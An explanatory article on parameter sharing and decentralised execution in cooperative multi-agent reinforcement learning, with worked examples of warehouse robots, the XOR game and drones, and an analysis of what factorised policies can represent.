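# Parameter sharing and decentralised execution in multi-agent reinforcement learning: what a factorised policy assumes

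## Teams that share a reward but not their observations

In reinforcement learning, a decision-maker acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-makers learn in the same environment, and in the cooperative case they all work for the same reward. Robots that serve one warehouse are a typical example. Such a team often cannot rely on a central computer while acting, because radio links drop and messages arrive late. Engineers therefore tend to give each member a policy that runs on its own sensors, and very often they give every member the same policy. This leaves only one policy to train, but it rests on assumptions about what kinds of teamwork separate, identical policies can produce.

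Suppose ten robots carry shelves to packing stations across a warehouse floor divided into cells. Each robot is an *agent*, one of several decision-makers in the same environment. At every step it picks one of five *actions*: stay, or move one cell north, south, east or west. The ten choices together make up the *joint action*. The *state* is a full description of the warehouse at that step, including the position and load of every robot, the location of every shelf and the orders still waiting. No robot has access to the state. Each gets only a *local observation*, such as the cells within range of its camera, and remembers its *observation history*, which is everything it has seen and done so far. The history can be much more useful than the latest observation. A robot that saw another turn into an aisle two steps ago has reason to think the aisle is still occupied, even if it can no longer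 see the entrance. The whole team receives a *common reward*, which might be one point for each shelf that reaches a packing station, whichever robot delivered it.

A *policy* is a rule that maps an agent's information to an action or, more often, to a probability for each action. The *joint policy* gives a probability to every joint action. If each robot draws its action separately, the joint probability is the product of the ten individual ones, and the joint policy is *factorised*. Many learning algorithms train two neural networks side by side. The *actor* is the policy, and it is the only one of the two that has to run on the warehouse floor. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and the training step makes an action more likely when it turned out better than the critic's estimate.

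### The formal model

The standard model of such a problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In a Markov decision process the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agents do not see the state, and "decentralised" that each acts on its own information. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists nine elements. In slightly altered notation they are ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

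- I is the finite set of agents, n in number. Here n = 10.
- S is the set of states, together with a probability distribution b₀ from which the first state comes.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. The set A of joint actions contains every combination of one action per agent.
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′. It depends on the joint action because robots get in each other's way: two that head for the same cell may both end up stuck.
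- R(s, **a**) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
- O(**o**, **a**, s′) is the probability that the agents receive the joint observation **o**, one observation each, after joint action **a** has led to s′. Sensor noise enters the model here.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps before the task ends.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Most work uses either a finite horizon or a discount below 1, and has no need of both.

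At each step, the environment is in some state s, and all agents choose actions at once without knowing what the others are choosing. The team receives the reward R(s, **a**), the environment draws a new state according to T, and each agent receives its own part of a joint observation drawn according to O. Each agent then appends its action and new observation to its history hᵢ. A solution is a set of local policies πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), one per agent, and the best solution maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards from the start.

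Some researchers leave the agent's own past actions out of the history. Amato points out that observations alone suffice for deterministic policies but may not for stochastic ones, since an agent that acts at random cannot reconstruct what it did. Other researchers drop the history and let the policy react only to the latest observation. The reward is never part of the history. It goes to the learning algorithm, so the trained robots can work in a building where no reward is computed.

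The nine elements also allow centralised control. If one computer read all ten histories and issued all ten commands, the problem would be an ordinary single-agent one with a very large set of actions. The Dec-POMDP differs only in restricting what each policy may take as input, and in the worst case this restriction makes the computation needed for an exact solution roughly doubly exponential.

### Two very small teams

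The warehouse combines noise, the need for memory and long delays before a reward. Researchers use games without these difficulties to isolate the effect of a policy's form. In the *XOR game*, named after the logical operation "exclusive or", two agents choose 0 or 1 at the same time. They share a reward of 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match.

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
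|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | 1 | 0 |

The game is a Dec-POMDP with two agents, one state, a one-step horizon and uninformative observations. Two robots play it when they reach two free charging bays at the same moment, with identical sensor readings and no way to communicate, and each must commit to a bay.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the XOR game to larger teams. In their *permutation game*, n agents each choose a number from 1 to n, and the team earns 1 if every number is chosen exactly once and 0 otherwise. With n = 2 this is the XOR game with different labels. With four agents, 4! = 24 of the 4⁴ = 256 joint actions earn the reward. With ten agents, 3,628,800 of the ten billion joint actions earn it, or about one in 2,756. The winning joint actions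 are equally good, and nothing the agents see favours one over another.

The simple two-player game is still used as a test case. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) relabels the two actions as −1 and +1 and targets a joint policy that plays each of the two winning pairs half the time.

### Who knows what, and when

The literature distinguishes three arrangements for such teams, according to how much information the agents, or the algorithm that trains them, can pool during training and during execution.

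Under central control, the robots pool all their information. At every step, a controller holds the histories of all ten robots, picks a joint action and sends each robot its part. Any method for training a single agent then works unchanged, and every action can depend on anything any robot has seen. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. With 5 options each, ten robots have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, joint actions, and each additional robot multiplies that number by five. A network with one output per joint action would need nearly ten million outputs for ten robots, and the robots would hardly ever try most of those actions during training.

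*Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2017) describes a central controller that takes every agent's observations as input but outputs a separate set of action probabilities for each agent. This reduces the number of outputs from |A|ⁿ to n|A|, where |A| is the number of actions one agent has, which gives 50 outputs for the ten robots. The joint policy is factorised even though the controller has all the observations. Choosing actions independently and having only local observations are therefore different restrictions, and a team can be under one without the other.

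The number of possible joint observations still grows with the size of the team. If each of 10 robots can receive 100 different observations, the team can receive 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, joint observations. A neural network does not have to list them, but it has to learn to act sensibly across them. Gupta and colleagues ran into this problem on a pursuit task in which 8 pursuers on a 16-by-16 grid had to trap evaders by surrounding them on four sides. With a feed-forward network, central control did worse than both of the schemes they tried in which each pursuer acted on its own observation. Central control also assumes that communication is fast, free and perfect at every step. This is not a problem when one machine plays a whole side. Amato gives the example of AlphaStar, the StarCraft-playing system, which commands all its units as a single agent. It copes with the number of joint actions by choosing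 the parts of each command one after another.

In fully independent learning, each robot runs its own learning algorithm on its own actions and observations plus the common reward, and treats the other robots as part of the environment. This is the only option when the robots must learn while working, with no joint training phase beforehand, and it suits teams whose members need different skills. But it is inherently unstable, because each robot's environment changes as the others learn. If the other robots happen to keep to the right-hand aisle, one robot may learn that the left-hand aisle is quick, but that aisle becomes slow once several robots have learned the same thing. Amato calls it an open question which assumptions would guarantee that independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns a value for each of its own actions, converges. Gupta and colleagues also point out that having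 ten learners means storing and training ten networks, none of which benefits from the others' experience.

The third and most common arrangement is *centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE). The team trains beforehand, typically in a simulator, where the algorithm can use every robot's history, the joint action and even the true state. In the warehouse, each robot has only its own actor and its own history. The robots don't use anything else from training, such as a critic that reads the full state. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) justify the arrangement with the example of a group of robots trained on a simulator, and concede that not every real problem allows it. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined CTDE, and adopts a broad reading that covers any information or coordination available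 during learning but missing at execution. On that reading, a team that trains one network on everybody's experience and then copies it to each member is doing CTDE, even without a central critic.

The second and third arrangements differ less than their names suggest. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, by Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, proves that if each agent has its own parameters and adjusts them by following the gradient of the common reward, using only its own history, the agents together make exactly the updates that a central algorithm would make to the whole factorised policy. This is because the gradient involves the logarithm of the joint policy's probability, which is a sum with one term per agent. Each agent's parameters appear only in its own term, so the other terms drop out of its gradient. The agents must learn at the same time and from the same episodes, and they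 are sure to approach only a local optimum, a point that no small adjustment improves. A central view of the team therefore does not by itself change the direction in which a factorised policy moves, though it can change how well the algorithm estimates that direction, with uneven results. According to Amato, methods with a centralised critic often perform about as well as those in which each agent has its own, and sometimes worse.

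### Early work on shared policies

The idea of planning centrally for agents who act separately goes back to the economics of teams in the 1950s, and the idea of giving learning agents a single policy goes back to Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Tan simulated hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid, and compared pairs that learned separately with pairs that used and updated one policy. The pairs with one policy learned much faster, since every step brought two updates, but both kinds ended up equally good. Tan assumed that one hunter kept the policy while the other sent in its sensations and received its actions back, so sharing required communication at every step. The reward was also not quite a common one, since it went only to hunters that took part in a capture. In 2000 Peshkin and colleagues distinguished a *joint controller*, which can give any probability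 to any joint action, from a *factored controller* made up of independent sub-policies, which can represent only some of what a joint controller can. They trained factored controllers with a small finite memory on a simulated game of soccer. Deep learning brought the shared policy and the factored controller together. In 2016 Foerster and colleagues trained one recurrent network, a network with a running memory, for all agents. At execution each agent had its own copy, its own memory and an input that identified the agent to the network. An earlier algorithm from Foerster's group, the Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Network, also used one network in total where independent learners would have one each, according to the survey *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In 2017 Gupta and colleagues applied the same approach to policy networks, called it parameter sharing,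 and judged it the most scalable of the three training schemes they compared. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, credit the deep version to Gupta's paper and to one by Chu and Ye from the same year, although the 2016 work indicates that Foerster's group was already sharing weights by then.

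## How one shared network acts for every agent, and how it is trained

When training ends, engineers copy the weights of the shared actor, written θ, onto each of the ten warehouse robots. The copies are identical and no longer change. The robots differ only in their memory state mᵢ, a list of numbers that a recurrent network updates at every step and that summarises the observation history hᵢ. At each step, every robot does the same four things on its own computer:

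1. It reads its sensors and obtains its local observation oᵢ.
2. It feeds oᵢ and mᵢ into the network, which returns a probability for each of the five actions and an updated memory state.
3. It draws one action from those probabilities, using its own random number generator.
4. It carries out the action and keeps the new memory state for the next step.

A robot can run this loop without another robot's observation, memory or action. Some systems replace the recurrent memory with a stack of the last few observations. For continuous actions, such as motor power, the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and the robot samples its action from that distribution.

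### From separate draws to a joint policy

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of any joint action into one factor per agent, whatever method the team uses to choose:

π(**a** | **h**) = π(a₁ | **h**) · π(a₂ | **h**, a₁) · … · π(aₙ | **h**, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Here **h** stands for the histories of all agents together. A central controller can make use of every term. The robots draw with separate random numbers and do not know each other's choices, so the earlier actions drop out of the conditions and ∏ᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ | **h**) remains. In this form each factor may still depend on the histories of the whole team, as Amato (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. But each robot feeds only its own observations into the network, which reduces **h** to hᵢ. The last change is to put the same weights into every factor. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021),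 in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a constraint on the joint policy, namely that θᵢ = θⱼ for every pair of agents. The result is

π_θ(**a** | **h**) = ∏ᵢ π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

Tied parameters are thus a third restriction, separate from independent choice and local information.

In this formula, the agents' actions are independent only conditional on their histories. Two robots that have both seen a blocked aisle will both tend to turn back, so over many runs their actions can be strongly correlated even though each robot samples its action separately.

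Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log π_θ(**a** | **h**) = Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ). A policy's entropy measures how unpredictable its choices are, and it equals the average negative log-probability of those choices. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the joint policy's entropy is the sum of the agents' entropies.

For example, two robots meet at a crossing, and each either goes or waits. Both use the same network, which has one input x, equal to 1 if the robot carries a shelf and 0 if not, and two weights, w = 2.23 and b = −0.85. The network computes a score wx + b and converts it into a probability of going, 1/(1 + e^−score). Robot 1 carries a shelf, so its score is 1.38 and it goes with probability 0.80. Robot 2 is empty, so its score is −0.85 and it goes with probability 0.30.

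| | Robot 2 goes (0.30) | Robot 2 waits (0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes (0.80)** | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| **Robot 1 waits (0.20)** | 0.06 | 0.14 |

In the most likely joint action, the loaded robot goes and the empty one waits. Its log-probability is −0.223 − 0.357 = −0.580, the natural logarithm of 0.56. The two robots' entropies, 0.500 and 0.611, add up to 1.111, which is the entropy of the four joint probabilities in the table.

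Both robots run the same two weights but behave differently because their inputs differ. A larger network can produce much larger differences in behaviour. *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga, 2025) simulates an economy in which one network makes the saving and working decisions of 20 households. Each household's productivity is among the inputs, so the network can represent different saving and working behaviour for each productivity type. Two agents with the same history get the same action probabilities unless another input, such as an agent identity, tells them apart.

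### How the gradient pools experience

Let J(θ₁, …, θₙ) be the team's expected discounted reward when agent i uses weights θᵢ. The probability of a whole episode is a product of the policies' probabilities and the environment's, and only the former depend on the weights. Differentiating the logarithm of that product therefore gives, for each agent,

∂J/∂θᵢ = E[ Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ,ₜ | hᵢ,ₜ) ]

where Gₜ is the reward from step t onwards, discounted back to the start of the episode. With separate policies each agent follows its own derivative, and, as Peshkin and colleagues showed, the other agents' terms vanish from it. Sharing sets every θᵢ to the same θ, and the ordinary chain rule then adds the derivatives up:

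dJ(θ, …, θ)/dθ = Σᵢ ∂J/∂θᵢ

Every agent's term now updates the same weights, so one step of an episode with ten robots supplies ten terms to the update.

In practice, algorithms replace Gₜ with the *advantage*, which is the outcome minus the critic's estimate. Subtracting the estimate reduces the noise in the gradient, and it leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's own action. The agent's action probabilities always sum to one, so a change in the weights that raises some of them lowers others by the same total. These changes therefore sum to zero, and they still do when multiplied by an estimate that is the same for every action.

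Suppose that at the crossing robot 1 went, robot 2 waited, and the advantage was 1. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the score is one minus the probability of going if the robot went, and minus that probability if it waited. Robot 1 contributes 0.20 to both w and b. Robot 2 contributes −0.30 to b and nothing to w, because its x is zero. The summed gradient is 0.20 for w and −0.10 for b. A step of size 1 raises the probability of the joint action from 0.56 to 0.59. With separate weights, the same step would have raised it to 0.65, because each robot would have had its own b. But the shared update changes both robots' policies, so if robot 2 arrives at the next crossing with a shelf, it will be slightly more likely to go than before the update.

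### When each agent has its own reward

The derivation assumed a common reward. In *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) study the pooled gradient when each agent receives its own reward. Let V̂(π₁, π₂) be the expected reward of an agent picked uniformly at random that follows π₁ while all the others follow π₂. They prove that the pooled gradient, averaged over agents, equals the gradient of V̂ with respect to its first argument only, evaluated with both arguments set to the current policy. This holds because each agent's term is the gradient of its own reward with respect to its own policy, with the other agents' policies fixed, and the average of these gradients is the gradient of the average reward.

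An update to the shared network is equivalent to giving every agent the current policy, choosing one agent at random, moving the weights in the direction that would raise that agent's reward if the other agents' policies stayed fixed, and then copying the new weights to every agent. Using data from all the agents gives a less noisy estimate of the same direction.

With a common reward, each agent's reward is J, and the pooled gradient is the team gradient divided by n. With individual rewards, the update omits how one agent's change affects the others. A robot that earns points only for its own deliveries may earn more by pushing through a crossing. The pooled gradient then trains all ten robots to push through, even if total deliveries fall.

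Such training aims for a policy from which no randomly chosen agent gains by deviating alone, which Vadori and colleagues call a *shared equilibrium*. They prove that if the game is "extended transitive", such a policy exists and a sequence of sufficiently large improvements comes close to it in finitely many steps. A game is extended transitive if some bounded measure of skill rises whenever a new policy gets noticeably more reward against the current policy than the current policy gets against itself. Rock-paper-scissors does not meet this condition because its improvements form a cycle. The XOR game also fails, because switching to 1 increases the reward when both agents choose 0 and switching to 0 increases it when both choose 1, so each choice would need a higher skill than the other.

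Driving simulation is a prominent use of parameter sharing with individual rewards. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trains one policy for all vehicles in a city, each with its own observations and rewards. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) randomises the weights of the reward's components for each vehicle and feeds them to the network, so that one set of parameters serves drivers with different priorities. But a policy trained only with copies of itself may rely too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), policies trained this way negotiated intersections without collisions in constructed scenarios but fell short of an earlier system on standard benchmarks, and this over-reliance was one likely cause.

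### The MAPPO training loop

The plain policy gradient uses each batch of experience for one gradient step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used single-agent algorithm, takes several steps on the same batch and limits how far they can move the policy. Yu, Velu and colleagues studied its multi-agent version, MAPPO, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021). One of their testbeds was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each allied unit is an agent and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy.

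The loop starts by running eight copies of the game for 400 steps each under the current policy, with weights θ_old. For every agent and step, the algorithm stores the observation, the memory states, the action, and the information needed to recompute the probability the policy gave that action. It also stores the reward and the global state.

The critic V_φ is a second network with its own weights φ. It runs only during training, so it can use any information in the simulator. Yu and colleagues found that concatenating all agents' observations worked badly, particularly with many agents, because the input becomes very long. The game's global state was shorter but left out details such as which attacks a given unit can make. The best critics received both the global state and the observation of the agent in question, in some cases with duplicated entries removed.

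Amato warns on theoretical grounds that a critic can be biased if it reads the state but no history. In a standard test problem, a tiger is hidden behind one of two doors, and two agents can listen for it before opening one. There are only two states, so the critic can output only two values. It cannot assign a higher value to having heard the tiger on the left ten times in a row than to having heard nothing, so it gives the agents no reason to listen. A critic that reads the histories as well as the state avoids this bias. State-only critics can still do well where agents see nearly everything, as in many of the StarCraft battles.

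From the critic's values the algorithm computes, for each step, the surprise

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and then the advantage Âₜ = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ δₜ₊ₗ, a method called generalised advantage estimation. If the critic's value rises from 4 to 5 with no reward in between and γ = 0.99, then δ = 0.95. The factor λ, usually 0.95, sets how strongly later surprises count. A small λ relies on the critic and inherits its errors, while a λ near 1 relies on the actual rewards and inherits their noise. When the critic's input is the same for every agent, so is the advantage, and a robot that stood idle gets the same credit as the one that delivered the shelf. Only averaging over many episodes separates them.

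The actor's update begins with a ratio for each agent,

ρᵢ = π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ) / π_θold(aᵢ | oᵢ)

which compares the new probability of the stored action with the old one. Here oᵢ stands for whatever the actor takes in, including memory. The agent's term is the smaller of two numbers:

min( ρᵢÂ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â )

The clip function cuts the ratio off at the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, if the empty robot waited with probability 0.70 and its advantage is positive, raising that probability improves the objective until the probability reaches 0.84, where the ratio is 1.2. Beyond that point the clipped term is the smaller one and stays constant, so this sample no longer affects the weights. If the advantage is negative, the same thing happens once the probability falls below 0.56. If an update moves the probability in the wrong direction, the objective is not clipped, so later steps can correct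 it. Each agent's ratio is clipped separately, so the product of all the ratios, and therefore the joint policy, can change much more.

The full objective averages over the B stored steps and the n agents:

L(θ) = (1/Bn) Σ_b Σᵢ [ min(ρᵢÂᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Âᵢ) + σ · S(π_θ(· | oᵢ)) ]

S is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, weighted by a small coefficient σ to encourage the policy to keep trying different actions. Since entropies add across agents, this term amounts to a bonus for the entropy of the joint policy. Before the first step all ratios equal 1, and the gradient of the clipped part is the pooled gradient derived above, with advantages in place of returns. The critic is trained at the same time to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the discounted reward that followed. A similar clip limits how far its estimates can move in one round.

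After several passes over the batch, the algorithm discards the data, the new weights become θ_old for every agent, and collection starts again. Yu and colleagues recommend more cautious updates than is usual for a single agent. They advise making at most ten passes on hard tasks and fifteen on easy ones, keeping ε below 0.2, and not splitting the batch. Keeping the batch whole gave the best result on 22 of 23 StarCraft maps. The researchers suspect that large updates worsen the instability caused by all agents learning at once.

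### IPPO and the value of a central critic

Independent PPO (IPPO) uses the same loop, including the clipping and the summed objective, but its critic reads only the agent's own observation. The surprise becomes δᵢ = r + γV(oᵢ′) − V(oᵢ), so agents with different observations get different advantages even though r is still the team's reward. In the usual implementation, all agents share one actor and one critic, so IPPO counts as centralised training despite its name.

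*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced IPPO and reported that it won 80% of its test battles on a hard map called *corridor*, against 0% for the MAPPO results then available. On another map it won 60% against 9%. In later experiments by Yu and colleagues the difference disappeared, with IPPO winning 98% on *corridor* and MAPPO 100%. The early gap probably had more to do with how researchers had built the central critic than with any harm from central information itself.

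In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, the central critic helped with five players but not with two. With two players, IPPO scored 24.0 out of 25 and MAPPO 23.9. With five, IPPO scored 20.8 and MAPPO 23.0. Hidden information and team size both seem to matter, though the experiment does not separate their effects.

### What sharing saves, and what it requires

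Sharing one network among all agents divides the number of parameters by the number of agents, compared with giving each agent its own network of the same size. The driving network in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* has about 2.7 million weights and controls 512 agents on each map. Separate networks would need nearly 1.4 billion weights in total.

Chu and Ye (2017), in *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that with N agents, sharing makes learning nearly N times faster, cuts network memory by a factor of nearly N and gives the network more varied situations to learn from. The number of samples does grow N-fold. In the StarCraft setup, 8 games of 400 steps yield 3,200 steps per round, which on a map with 27 allied units become 86,400 samples for one network. But the units fight the same battles and receive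 the same reward, so their samples are far from independent, and N is better read as an upper limit on the speedup. The advantage should be largest where agents do the same job in different situations, as cars in a city do.

Adding agents gives more data per round without making the actor larger. The batch still takes more computation and memory, and the critic's input also grows if it lists every agent.

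To share one network at execution, all agents need the same set of actions, and their observations must list the same quantities in the same order. Yu and colleagues shared weights in every benchmark except one, in which a speaker must direct a listener to a landmark. The speaker and listener have different observations and actions, so each had its own network. Padding shorter inputs and outputs with empty entries can let agents with such differences share one network.

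The method has also been used outside simulation. In *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues (2025) trained three small drones to carry a load on cables and control its position and tilt. They used MAPPO with a common reward and a critic that received the full state. Each drone's actor receives the load's pose, the target, the drone's own state and an index identifying the drone, over the last three steps. The drones exchange no messages and coordinate through the load's motion. Training took 17 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the policy then flew real drones without further training.

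The researchers compared the shared policy with a central controller that plans for all drones at once by solving an optimisation problem. On the same small onboard computer, the policy took 6 milliseconds per decision and the controller took 78. For six drones the controller's time rises to 267 milliseconds, while the policy's stays at 6 because each drone computes only its own action. The policy was somewhat less accurate, with an average position error during a manoeuvre of 0.52 metres against the controller's 0.45, although the controller had a planned path to follow. With four drones the policy's error grew to 0.92 metres, possibly because four cables over-constrain the load. When the researchers took over one of three drones and made it pull the load away, the other two compensated. A policy that observed all the drones' states failed this test because it depended on the third drone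 behaving as it had in training.

In *CrazyMARL*, Lorentz, Wahba and colleagues (2025) trained a similar team with IPPO. One actor and one critic learn from all the drones' data, and the critic gets no more information than the actor. Each of the two palm-sized drones runs the same policy, which sets the motor power directly 250 times a second. In simulation, the policy recovered from harsh starting conditions, such as slack cables, in 80% of cases, compared with 44% for a conventional decentralised controller.

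Neither policy transfers directly to a larger team, even though the number of weights hardly depends on team size. The CrazyMARL drones observe the position of every teammate, and Zeng's index has one entry per drone, so adding a drone makes the input too long for the network. The driving network avoids this problem because it takes in surrounding vehicles as a set of variable size.

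## What agents lose by choosing their actions independently

The effect of independent choice is easiest to see without the other two restrictions. Suppose that all ten warehouse robots receive the full state and that each has its own network, with no shared parameters. The only remaining restriction is that each robot samples its action independently, without knowing what the others have drawn. The central controller of Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer, which has separate outputs for each agent, comes close to this arrangement, as does the DCMAC algorithm in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026).

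### What a product can represent

A joint policy for the ten robots assigns a probability to each of nearly ten million joint actions. A factorised policy needs only 40 numbers, four per robot, because each robot's fifth probability follows from the other four. It therefore cannot represent most joint distributions.

With two agents, the joint policy is a table of probabilities with one row for each action of agent 1 and one column for each action of agent 2. If the agents sample independently, each row is agent 2's action probabilities multiplied by the probability of agent 1's action, so the table is a rank-one matrix. *A Cordial Sync* (Jain, Weihs et al., 2020) describes the limits of independent sampling in these terms. It studies two simulated agents that carry a piece of furniture through a living room. Each has 13 actions, and only 16 of the 169 pairs are compatible at any moment,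 since the furniture does not move if the agents pull in different directions.

Choosing actions independently also limits which joint actions can occur. Under a product policy, a joint action has positive probability exactly when every agent gives positive probability to its own part. A pair that sometimes plays (0, 1) and sometimes (1, 0) in the XOR game must therefore also sometimes play (0, 0) and (1, 1), and lose. A mixture of (0, 1) and (0, 0) forces no other joint actions, because only agent 2's action varies. In general, a product policy that plays two joint actions differing in the choices of d agents also plays every recombination of them, 2ᵈ joint actions in total.

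Peshkin and colleagues illustrate this with a meal. One controller picks the drink, vodka or milk, and another picks the food, pickles or cereal. They stipulate that the best diet is a random mixture: vodka with pickles 10% of the time, and milk with cereal the other 90%. Two controllers that draw separately can match each of these frequencies, with vodka 10% of the time and pickles 10% of the time, but they cannot match the pairing:

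| | Pickles (0.10) | Cereal (0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| **Vodka (0.10)** | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| **Milk (0.90)** | 0.09 | 0.81 |

If one controller chooses vodka 10% of the time and the other independently chooses pickles 10% of the time, the diner gets a mismatched meal 18% of the time and vodka with pickles only 1% of the time. Changing these probabilities reduces one fault only by worsening another. If both controllers lower theirs to 5%, mismatches fall to 9.5%, but vodka with pickles falls to 0.25%.

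### Total correlation

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence puts a number on this loss. For a target distribution p over joint actions and a policy q, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(**a**) log [ p(**a**) / q(**a**) ]

The KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p/q) over joint actions drawn from p. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if q gives zero probability to a joint action that has positive probability under p.

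Now let q be a product of individual policies qᵢ. The logarithm of q again splits into one term per agent, and each term depends on the target only through pᵢ, the distribution of agent i's own action under p. Writing H for entropy and collecting terms gives

D(p ‖ ∏ᵢ qᵢ) = [ Σᵢ H(pᵢ) − H(p) ] + Σᵢ D(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ)

The last sum measures how far each agent is from the target's individual frequencies, and it is zero when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. The bracket is the *total correlation* of the target, the amount by which the sum of the agents' separate entropies exceeds the entropy of their joint behaviour. It does not contain q, so no product can come closer to the target than this, and the product of the pᵢ comes exactly this close. *On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result for language models that choose all the words of a translation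 at once.

If the target in the XOR game is an equal mixture of the two winning pairs, each agent's action is a fair coin flip, which has 1 bit of entropy. The joint action is a fair choice between two pairs, so it also has 1 bit of entropy, and the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The closest product distribution is two independent fair coins, which win half the time. The same calculation for the meal gives 0.47 bits.

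In the permutation game with n agents, let the target be an even mixture of all n! winning joint actions. Each agent's own action is then uniform over n numbers, so the total correlation is

n log n − log n! = log nⁿ − log n!

That is 1 bit for two agents, 3.4 bits for four and 11.4 bits for ten. For large teams, each further agent adds about 1.44 bits. In the closest product policy, every agent picks a number uniformly at random. This policy wins with probability n!/nⁿ, the share of joint actions that earn the reward, which is 9.4% for four agents.

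The loss can stay bounded as the team grows. *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which exactly one of N agents must act, with a target that picks the agent uniformly at random. In the closest product distribution, each agent acts with probability 1/N, and the loss is (N − 1) log [N/(N − 1)]. This is 1 bit for two agents and stays below 1.45 bits for any N, and the closest product wins at least 36% of the time. (The paper's theorem states a lower bound of log N, but this is wrong for three or more agents. For three, the paper's own formula gives 1.17 bits, while log₂ 3 is 1.58.) The permutation game is harder because every agent's choice constrains every other agent's.

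### Why a common reward seldom requires dependence

The KL divergence measures how well a policy reproduces a target distribution, but reproducing that distribution is often not the team's goal. In the XOR game, two robots that always play (0, 1) win every time, yet by this measure they are infinitely far from the fair mixture of (0, 1) and (1, 0) because they never play (1, 0). Two robots that flip independent fair coins are as close to the mixture as a product distribution can be, but they win only half the time.

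A team that cares only about expected reward can always settle on a single joint action. In a one-step game, the expected reward of a joint policy is Σ π(**a**) r(**a**), an average of the rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so always choosing the best joint action is at least as good as any mixture. This deterministic policy is also a product of individual policies, since each of the ten robots chooses its part with probability one. The robots lose no expected reward by choosing independently because there is no randomness to correlate.

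The argument extends to tasks with many steps. Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, prove it for teams whose reward depends on everything all the agents have done, such as drones that monitor roads and gain little from a road that one of them has just visited. They treat the current state and the whole team's history as one large state, and allow any joint distribution over actions at every step. At the last step, the expected reward is linear in that distribution, so some single joint action is best. The same then holds for each earlier step, working backwards. This gives the team a deterministic rule, and each drone can carry out its own part because every drone knows the state and history on which the rule depends. Peshkin and colleagues reached the same conclusion for the simpler case in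 which the reward depends only on the current state and action, and the agents need no memory.

A team can also move from a random product policy to a deterministic one without losing reward at any step. If the two XOR players choose 1 with probabilities p and q, their expected reward is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). At p = q = ½, the reward is ½. For a fixed q, the expression is linear in p, so either p = 0 or p = 1 is at least as good as any value in between. Moving p to 1 leaves the reward at ½, and then moving q to 0 raises it to 1. The same procedure works for any number of agents, changing one agent at a time. However, the agents must be able to follow different rules, which they can't do if they share parameters and receive identical inputs.

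Some losses that researchers attribute to independence have a different cause. Gupta, Hare and colleagues call independent execution structurally suboptimal and give the example of five drones of which exactly two must climb to relay messages. If each drone climbs with the same probability, the best probability is 2/5, and the team succeeds 34.56% of the time. But with separate policies, drones 1 and 2 can always climb while the others never do, and the team always succeeds. The loss therefore comes from making all five drones follow the same rule. Their formal proof uses two agents that must both match a coin neither can see. A factorised policy wins half the time, but so does a central controller that cannot see the coin, so here the loss comes from missing information.

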